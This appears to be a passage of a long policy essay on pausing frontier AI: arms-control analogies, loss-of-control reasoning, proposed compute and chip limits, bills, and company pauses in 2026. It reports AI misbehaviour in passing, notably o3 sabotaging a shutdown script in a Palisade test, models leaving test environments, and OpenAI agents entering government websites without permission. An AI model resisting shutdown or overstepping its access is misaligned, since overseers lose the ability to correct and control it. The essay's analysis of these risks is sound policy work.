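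The lack of a demonstration also has an advantage. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so a pause would require countries to forgo a power they might get. That is usually easier than giving up one they have, as the United States would have had to do with its bombs in 1946.

#### Speed of change

Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War. An AI treaty that took that long would come too late, after many new generations of models had been released.

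Fast progress in AI also makes rules go out of date. A bomb design from 1945 would still destroy a city, so a limit on bombs stays useful for decades, but a compute cap becomes looser as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, then after two years a developer could stay under the cap and train a system that would once have needed eight times as much compute. Regulators would need to revise the cap often, and each revision would give companies another chance to weaken it.

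### Is there anything to count?

Most of the nuclear treaties worked by counting. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to apply this "count-and-cap" approach to AI. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries compete over chips, engineers and electricity, none of which Dodge and Hochberg consider suited to inspections or ceilings. They say that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article and that they edited it.

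This is a strong objection to a treaty that allows peaceful uses of AI and forbids military ones. It is weaker against a limit on training new frontier models, because that limit would apply however the models were later used. Regulators would have to count large groups of chips and measure the power they draw, which is difficult but closer to counting missile silos than to reading every answer a model gives. The record of SALT I suggests the bigger risk is that developers would obey the limit and improve whatever it left out, such as their methods.

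Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to unilaterally deny China chips and chipmaking tools and to develop AI as quickly as possible. They also claim that chips are poorly suited to treaty ceilings. These views are compatible, since blocking a sale is easier than inspecting a rival's data centre. But if chips are scarce enough for export controls to work, that scarcity would also help a treaty.

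Critics also argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. If neither side cheated, a freeze would preserve the American lead, just as a nuclear test ban favours the country with the most test data. The objection therefore depends on how much China could gain by cheating before anyone noticed.

Someone can also accept the aims of nuclear arms control but doubt that its enforcement would carry over to AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) finds some useful lessons in the comparison but points out that governments can easily notice when nuclear assets move, while they can hardly stop an openly released model from spreading. This seems sensible, and it is a reason to prefer limits on large training runs to limits on who may hold a finished model.

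Ferguson defends the comparison more fully. He argues that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, and that it currently has neither. He shows why rivals might want an agreement but says much less about whether they could enforce one.

### What changes if the builder can lose control

A government controls its nuclear weapons and chooses their targets, so a country that disarms alone gives up power that its rival keeps. Sceptics of an AI pause apply the same reasoning to advanced AI.

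That reasoning depends on the builder staying in control. If engineers build a superintelligence they can't control, the system gains power over both their country and its rival, so their country gains no advantage. A government that expected this would have a selfish reason to stop even without a treaty, just as it would abandon a reactor it expected to melt down.

However, a meltdown mainly hurts the country that owns the reactor and its neighbours, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it. Suppose two countries each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 36%, which falls to 20% if one country stops. But in the other 80% of cases, the rival has a superintelligence that it controls, and the country that stopped has nothing to match it.

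The possibility of losing control of frontier AI gives each country a reason to stop developing it, but each still has reason to fear a rival that continues and succeeds. A shared pause would reduce both dangers. How a government should weigh them depends on how likely it thinks loss of control is, and on how much worse that would be than living under a rival's power.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth uses game theory to describe the difference. The Cold War resembled a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side is tempted to betray the other but rivals who meet repeatedly can reach a stable arrangement. He thinks AI is more like Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses, but if neither swerves, they crash.

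The game of chicken shows why racing can be irrational even for someone who wants to win, but it is misleading about one-sided pauses. Swerving prevents the crash even if only one driver does it, but a country that stops alone can't prevent a catastrophe if its rival goes on to build an AI that nobody controls.

Governments never had perfect control of nuclear weapons either. The *Foreign Affairs* essay recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo against American forces. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. Within a year, the two governments set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban. A danger that neither side fully controlled probably helped persuade them to cooperate, but both kept their weapons because owning them still brought power.

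#### If AI stays under control

If developers can keep very advanced AI under control, countries face incentives like those around nuclear weapons, and perhaps stronger ones. The first country to build it might gain an advantage that no other could overcome, so stopping alone would be extremely risky and a rival's secret work would be a serious threat.

AI Frontiers doubts that AI gives anyone this sort of advantage. It argues that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with performance. It concedes that superintelligence might be different, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. It favors governing AI by sector, through bodies like those that set aviation standards and approve medicines.

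This criticism of the nuclear comparison is reasonable, but it also weakens the sceptics' case against a pause. If AI's value rises gradually, a country that gives up three months of its lead loses only a little of its advantage. The argument that losing any ground could be fatal holds only if AI is as decisive as the bomb. However, someone who expects only gradual effects will also see less need for a pause.

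#### A belief that governments may not share

The nuclear comparison is therefore strongest for people who think AI will be both decisive and controllable. Nobody can yet prove them right or wrong. Dodge and Hochberg report a May 2025 test by the research group Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still bypassed the script in seven. These contrived tests of a now-old model show that a model can resist a shutdown, but they fall far short of showing that a developer who seriously tried to stop one would fail.

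The same article says that AI is developing "a mind of its own", in layman's terms, yet concludes that the United States should go as fast as possible. If the first claim is meant seriously, the article needs to explain why going faster would leave the United States in control of what it builds. American developers may be more likely to keep control than Chinese ones, but that needs evidence, and a hurried developer has less time to be careful.

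Even if loss of control were likely, governments would act on what they believed about the risk. Chinese leaders who think they can control advanced AI will see an American halt as an opportunity. Leaders may accept that others could lose control but trust their own engineers, which would give each side a reason to continue. One side's warnings would therefore do less to bring about a shared pause than evidence both governments can check for themselves. American and Soviet scientists worked together on detecting nuclear tests, and similar joint research on how models escape control might help.

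People may also be able to control AI for some time and then lose control. If the next three generations of AI are controllable and the fourth is not, each country has a reason to build the first three and then stop. But nobody knows which generation will be the last controllable one, and a country close behind its rival will be tempted to build one more. Countries therefore have a good reason to agree on a stopping point early, although governments will find it hard to give up useful models to avoid a danger that might be several generations away.

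### Other technologies that people held back

Nuclear weapons are only one precedent. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, surveyed a range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and warned about selection effects. A technology that nobody built leaves fewer traces than one that people built despite objections, so we may underestimate how often restraint works. We can also overestimate it when advocates collect successes, or count a technology as restrained when there was little demand for it.

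Biological weapons are the closest match to an AI that might escape its builder's control, since a disease can spread back to the people who released it. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The United States gave up little, because its officials considered the weapons unreliable and it already had nuclear weapons. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, yet the programme continued.

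This case supports the sceptics' argument about cheating much more strongly than most of the nuclear record does. It also shows that a state may build a weapon even when doing so puts the state itself in danger. But two decades of cheating gave the Soviet Union no visible advantage over the United States, which could deter it in other ways. A secret lead in superintelligence might be much harder to offset.

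The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. When illegal production in eastern China raised emissions in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the atmosphere, and the emissions later fell. But companies had substitutes for these chemicals, while AI developers have no obvious substitute for more capable models. Scientists also can't detect a secret training run by measuring the atmosphere.

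Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed cloned baby. But few people wanted one, and a cloned child would give no country an advantage over its rivals, so we can learn little about AI from this case.

Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops is more relevant because it was one-sided and the crops were profitable. The European Union stopped approving new ones from the late 1990s until 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina carried on, and Europe now imports millions of tonnes of modified soya a year for animal feed. The resistance largely kept these crops out of European fields. It achieved much less for Europeans who thought the technology was dangerous wherever people used it, and advocates of a one-sided AI pause have the same problem.

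## Which rules have been proposed, and what would each one stop?

Several groups have now written rules for slowing or stopping frontier AI that are detailed enough to work out what each would stop. The international rules depend on the United States and China acting together. The others would apply to American companies, or to people who want to build data centres in a particular state.

### A worldwide cap on training

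The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning every training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

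This ban starts far below the frontier. GPT-4 used about 21 times the permitted training compute in 2023, and Grok 3 used about 350 times. Even DeepSeek-R1 would have used four times the limit. People could keep using these models because the agreement covers new training. It also makes exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

Companies could evade a cap on training by training in private, so the agreement also covers chips. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones and put inspectors where they run. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. By a rough calculation, a private cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations. It could pass 10^22 in under three weeks, though, and carry out a run that should have had approval.

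The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or that undermines the monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here because better methods would otherwise let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap. They expect the ban to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, and they propose enforcing it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

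The United States and China would run the agreement together. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips, then sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt its project by other means. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, and some of those were air strikes.

The largest gap in the proposed rules is the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because controlling how models are run would take more invasive measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise argues that limits on training become less relevant once dangerous systems exist. Such systems may be close, given that several companies have reported models leaving their test environments without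 permission.

### Chips that run models but can't train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause." Chipmakers would switch from producing chips that can train frontier models to producing inference-only chips. In an interview with Nautilus, two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, suggest that the pause last about ten years. People could keep using approved models throughout. Governments would register the existing training chips, check how their owners use them, and retire them as replacements arrive.

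The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has paused. It would also need the cooperation of a few suppliers. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, note that ASML relies on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and that one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and considers a complete halt to new production feasible.

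*The Closing Window* (2026) judges that chips already sold are considerably harder to track than new ones. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) says that he and his co-authors on the working paper found that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggled chips in China alone made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Reaching 99.9% would therefore require the Chinese government to help find chips that it may prefer not to disclose.

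#### Can a chip really be inference-only?

Holliday writes that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. To train a model, a developer runs calculations backwards through it to find how each of its numbers should change, and the chip then has to store the new numbers. Holliday adds that the chip could also block any model that regulators haven't approved.

The firmest way to do this is to etch a finished model into the silicon, as the Canadian company Taalas already does. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas's first chip contains a Meta model with eight billion parameters and, by the company's untested figures, runs it 74 times as fast as a leading Nvidia chip. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips, and Taalas has not yet shown that such a setup works.

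Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* quotes analysts who doubt that many businesses want hardware that is useless once a better model appears. Eichengreen and colleagues make the good counterpoint that a pause would stop better models from appearing.

The behavior of a model etched into a chip can still be changed. The Taalas chip has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra numbers that change how a model behaves without altering the etched numbers. Someone could use a few older chips to train an adapter, then load it into that memory.

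More flexible inference chips raise a larger doubt, because training and inference use much of the same arithmetic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between the two may stop being a reliable basis for rules. In post-training, for example, a model attempts thousands of tasks and the developer reinforces whatever worked. The attempts are inference, so inference-only chips could do that part of the work unless they ran only finished, approved models. Even then, they could produce worked answers for training another model on older chips. The restriction to approved models is at least as important as the ban on training operations, and engineers would want to test it against attacks before relying on it.

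The English version of the op-ed, in Mint, adds that with no new competitors, the companies that own the approved models could become monopolists, so governments would have to regulate their prices.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, would let AI advance much further before stopping. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

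Under the proposal summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited clusters and would have to make their research transparent. Safety research would continue during the pause. Chip production would also continue, which would shorten the time a cheater needs. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group wants the benefits of AI without the risks.

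Plan A would allow the systems that Scher and colleagues most want to prevent. An AI that matches top experts at everything could also do AI research, and they want to halt before that point. The disagreement is partly about whether such systems could help people solve the safety problems during the pause. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problems or may not be under control themselves. If they are wrong, stopping early would mean losing a great deal of useful help, but if they are right, dangerous systems would already exist when Plan A's pause began.

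### Four options for American companies

A national rule doesn't need a treaty. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project. They call the list tentative and say it took them most of a week. All four options would bind only American companies, but Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese developers to slow down too, because they would have less to copy.

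The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only in-house. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. That requirement would also stop any safety research that needs compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) therefore considers a variant that redirects the freed compute to safety work.

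Another option is to set minimum shares for how a company uses its compute. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including training. SemiAnalysis projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will use about 62% of their compute for training by late 2026, so the rule would cut that share by more than 90%. Auditors would check that the company had published nearly all the code and results from its safety research, so they wouldn't have to judge whether each project was truly about safety. A company that used its safety share to build better models would be revealing its methods to competitors, including Chinese ones.

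However, a percentage doesn't limit the absolute amount of compute. If a company's total compute tripled every year, 5% of it would equal 62% of today's total in a little over two years. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities, for instance with Epoch AI's index, and adjust the floors.

Their third option is a lag, under which companies could use a model for their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Companies could still train models of any size, so the rule would slow them only to the extent that the newest models are better at research than those from nine months before. Lifland and colleagues would use either the lag or the floors, but not both.

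The last option is a ceiling on risk. A company would have to write a safety case (a structured argument that its system is safe enough), and independent assessors would estimate the remaining risk. The company could go ahead as long as the estimate stayed under the ceiling. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal rule because it rewards companies for choosing safer methods, even if they are slower. But they warn that the estimates are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them.

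The proposal's example of a ceiling is 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit would run an 11% risk over a year. If five companies did so independently, the combined risk would be 45%. Legislators would surely want a far lower limit, but nobody can yet estimate these risks well enough to tell 1% from 0.1%.

### The bills in Congress

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon, which opposes the bill. The export ban would stop companies from installing the same chips abroad, but they could still train new models on the capacity they already have.

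Congress has not passed the bill. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A second bill, which Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, deals with AI models directly. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

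The summary contains no compute threshold, so the bill's reach depends on its definition of superintelligence, which is AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale in 2026 meet the first test. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes narrower wording, under which the AI must exceed people "across most domains". Because the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, the wording could determine whether companies have to delete products that millions of people use.

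The pause would end when the agency was ready, so the president would have a lot of influence over its length. A president could shorten the pause by staffing the agency quickly and having it adopt lenient rules, or extend it for years by moving slowly. Donald Trump told the United Nations that month that he would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its supporters have more hope for the next Congress. Krueger quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI to be at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of that Congress.

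### Pauses on data centres

Local rules have done much better with voters. Krueger reports that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 went against the industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on data-centre construction. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire adopted a similar demand and won re-election.

Voters complained about higher power bills and nearby server farms. Krueger, who runs a non-profit that warns about AI, believes they also wanted a pause on AI itself. Some surely did, though the October poll suggests many had other worries.

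A moratorium on construction in Texas would do little to stop frontier training there. OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Stargate site in Texas. Fithian estimates that the training used more than 100,000 chips and lasted four to six months. OpenAI could train a successor in the same buildings, and could replace the chips with newer ones that do more calculations for the same electricity. If it needed a bigger site, it could look for one in another state.

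Enough local bans might make compute scarcer and more expensive everywhere. Companies would then have to choose between serving customers and training new models. They might cut training, but they might also raise prices and let customers bear the shortage. Krueger himself says that a moratorium on new data centres isn't enough and that governments need to target the chips.

### How fixed limits age

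PauseAI's website shows how outdated a fixed limit can become. In 2025 a critic noticed that it still proposed banning any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, unless its developer could guarantee its safety. GPT-4 had scored about 86% in 2023, when it was among the most capable models. Two years later, many models exceeded that score and had done no obvious harm. The site's billion-parameter limit would have covered even OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which could barely write a coherent story.

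A defender of PauseAI replied that the page was probably outdated, and read it as proposing to keep current AI and regulate anything stronger. That is a fair reading of a campaign website, but a court would have to apply the number in the law. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* also points to chokepoints that don't depend on a test score, such as ASML's machines, which have remote kill-switches.

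Compute caps weaken more predictably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would have taken about 8 × 10^23 operations by March 2026, just within their cap. A developer could match Grok 3 within the cap by mid-2030.

Regulators could cut the cap to a third of its level every year to keep up with this progress. But after a little over four years, the ban would start at 10^22 operations, where Scher and colleagues now want only monitoring to begin. The same progress would also weaken the chip limit. After three years, a legal cluster of 16 H100s could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 in about nine months.

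Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who revised the cap every year could easily act too late. These figures are the best argument for restricting research, though doing so would be unpleasant.

The hardwired pause is even more vulnerable to better training methods because it would last so long. Eichengreen and colleagues say it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If training became three times as efficient every year for ten years, a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need only two, which inspectors would have no hope of finding. A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers would have fewer chips for testing new methods, though nobody knows by how much. If training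 became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the same run would need about 1,700 chips, which inspectors might find.

A cap on training also doesn't cover what developers do with a model afterwards. European law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that models below this threshold can reach frontier-level results if users run them with more compute, for instance by letting them reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model solves a hard task once in 20 attempts and a computer can check the answers, 60 attempts would produce a correct answer 95% of the time.

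Extra inference can weaken a cap on training compute, but how much depends on who pays for it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between inference that improves results for customers and inference that companies use internally as part of more complex training. Customers pay for extra inference each time they ask a hard question, which limits how much it weakens the cap. Internal inference can produce lasting gains in the next model, so a cap should count it as training compute.

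### A standing ban or a trigger?

A rule could instead apply only when a danger appears. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all frontier developers stop certain research and development whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They would resume after analysing those capabilities and putting adequate safeguards in place. Developers could go ahead with harmless models, however much compute they used.

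Developers have a reason not to look hard for the danger, or to report it, if they expect a discovery to stop their work, so outsiders would have to run the tests. A false alarm would also stop every company, not just the one whose model was tested. If five companies each tested four models a year, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one needless pause in any given year. Companies would then lobby for a rule that almost never triggers a pause.

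A trigger may also start a pause too late. *AI breakout time* argues that each model helps to build its successor, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than the fifth before it. The later the pause comes, the less time a rogue developer needs to reach those capabilities. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, so they prefer a standing limit with a wide margin.

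In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it noted that the flaw behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. The order shows that a government can act quickly against one company. But it stopped the use of existing models, not the training of new ones, and it didn't apply to competitors with the same flaw.

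A law could combine a standing cap on the largest training runs, where the next surprise is most likely, with a trigger for smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. Its drafters would still have to set the cap low enough to leave time to react and high enough that people accept it.

### The rules compared

In the table, the main gap is the easiest way for frontier AI to advance while everyone obeys the rule.

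| Rule | Thing limited | Actors bound | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, large chip clusters, some research | United States, China and other members | More effective use of existing models |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train models | United States, China and chip suppliers | Better methods on the remaining training chips |
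| Plan A | Frontier development from 2035 to 2040 | United States and China | Progress before 2035 |
| All compute to customers | Any improvement of frontier models | American companies | Development abroad |
| Compute floors | Share of compute left for improving models | American companies | Growth in total compute |
| Nine-month lag | Use of new models in AI research | American companies | Larger training runs |
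| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk from each company | American companies | Training that assessors wrongly call safe |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New AI computing capacity and related exports | Builders and exporters in the United States | Training on existing capacity |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence, and advanced AI until rules exist | People and companies under American law | Lenient rules from the new agency |
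| Local moratoria | New data centres | Builders in one state or town | Training at existing sites or elsewhere |
| Coordinated pausing | Some research after a danger sign | Participating developers | Training before anyone notices the danger |

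## What happens if one company or one country stops alone?

A rule is most likely to backfire if it stops the most careful developer and leaves less careful ones free to continue. One of them may then be the first to build the most dangerous systems. This could happen when one company pauses by choice, or when a government binds only its own companies, as several of the proposed American rules would.

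Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A developer that burns a lead slows down only while it stays ahead, so the size of its lead limits how much time it can gain. A developer that drops out accepts that others will overtake it. It can still publish safety research for them to use, but they decide how the most capable systems get built. The backfire argument is much stronger against dropping out than against burning a lead.

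### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in the February 2026 version. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the most capable models.

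A comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates this reasoning with example numbers. Suppose advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but a 60% chance if a competitor does. If each is equally likely to build it first, the overall chance is 70%. It falls to 60% if Anthropic stops for good.

Under the same beliefs, a short delay could instead slightly raise the overall chance of a good outcome. If the delay cut Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 45% but raised the chance that Anthropic's own AI goes well from 80% to 85%, the overall chance would be about 71%.

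Every leading company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them pauses. The blogger Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, or why the company would notice in time if it couldn't.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

According to The AI Daily Brief, employees of AI companies claimed in the July 2026 letter that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, but within months each of their companies had slowed down slightly on its own.

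In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* gives two reasons for the pause: a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and early signs that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, but continued with smaller runs and evaluations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up.

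OpenAI paused again in late September, this time to stop training its most advanced models after its agents entered government websites without permission. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, and gave no date. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same week OpenAI stopped training.

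On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as people intend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

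Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. If a company finished a better model every seven weeks, its researchers could use the newest one for five of those weeks with a 14-day wait, but would always be at least one model behind with a 60-day wait.

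#### How much really stopped

Anthropic kept selling its existing models and released two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for part of the delay. Pre-training is now only a small part of training work, so a company that delays it can still use most of its training chips to improve its existing models. The delay should matter more later, when engineers would otherwise have had a stronger base model to improve.

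Nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates of its delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when pre-training begins. But in the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even this critic believes that some part of the schedule moved.

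How much a company loses by stopping alone is just as hard to measure. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would give up about as much progress as it would have in 12 weeks in 2025.

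Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches explains that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise tells us very little about how the delay affected the company. An earlier delay is better evidence that the company lost something by waiting. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". However, he has an interest in presenting his company as willing to make sacrifices, and that delay was to a release, not to training.

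So a company can stop part of its work for a few weeks and remain a leading developer. But the 2026 pauses can't show what a long or complete halt would do. The models that competitors released in those weeks came from training they had finished earlier, so any ground that OpenAI or Anthropic lost would show up only months later. Both companies also slowed down within the same four months, so each had at least one main rival that was slowing down too.

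### How long a halted country stays ahead

No country has stopped, so the evidence about countries comes from models. The most detailed is in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan. It has a leader and a follower, and rates their AI on a scale from 0 (AI can do machine learning engineering by itself) to 1 (AI surpasses human scientists in every field).

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which includes copying published methods, training on the leader's outputs and theft:

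dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

The left side is the follower's speed, and F and F_B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower. The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts at a speed set by a_B, grows at rate γ as the follower gets more compute, and grows further as better AI helps with the research (φ). The part after the plus sign is copying, which closes a fixed share of the gap, δ, each month and stops once the gap is gone. Gan sets δ at 10.6%.

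In the model, the follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because copying slows as the gap closes. In a simpler version, where the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, it closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in a little over eight. By the end, it relies almost entirely on its own research.

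Gan took both the six-month and 12-month figures from judgments by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much the follower must be copying for both to be true. The result, 81%, depends on those judgments, and nobody has measured it.

The think tank IFP estimates that top American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which suggests a shorter catch-up time. In the model, four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would do its own research at a quarter of the leader's speed. Gan's main case puts the follower's speed at about an eighth of the leader's. In a variant where it is slightly above a quarter, the follower catches up in about nine months.

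A leading company can pause for even less time before a competitor catches up. Under the same model, assuming no copying, a rival with equal compute that was two months behind would draw level in just under eight weeks. That is longer than Anthropic's six-week delay but shorter than a three-month halt.

#### Would an American pause slow China too?

Lifland and colleagues defend American rules by arguing that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less to copy or steal. In Gan's main case, the follower's average speed halves once the leader stops.

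But this effect fades as the gap closes, and it never stops the follower completely. The follower's research also speeds up as it buys more chips. A slowdown in China therefore gives the United States more time to use up its lead, but doesn't make it safe for the United States to stop altogether.

If the leader goes slowly instead of stopping, it can stay ahead for much longer. In the model, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on making AI more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.85% of its compute and still reach the top of the scale first, provided its total compute kept growing. If the leader cut the share to 0.5% and spent a quarter of its compute on safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

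### National rules that raise the world's risk

A rule can be unsafe even if the leader stays ahead. With research cut to 0.85% of compute, the leader would take 47 months instead of 18 to reach the top of the scale, and the follower would be building dangerous systems for much of that time. Gan therefore estimates the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world when the leader adopts a rule and the follower keeps racing.

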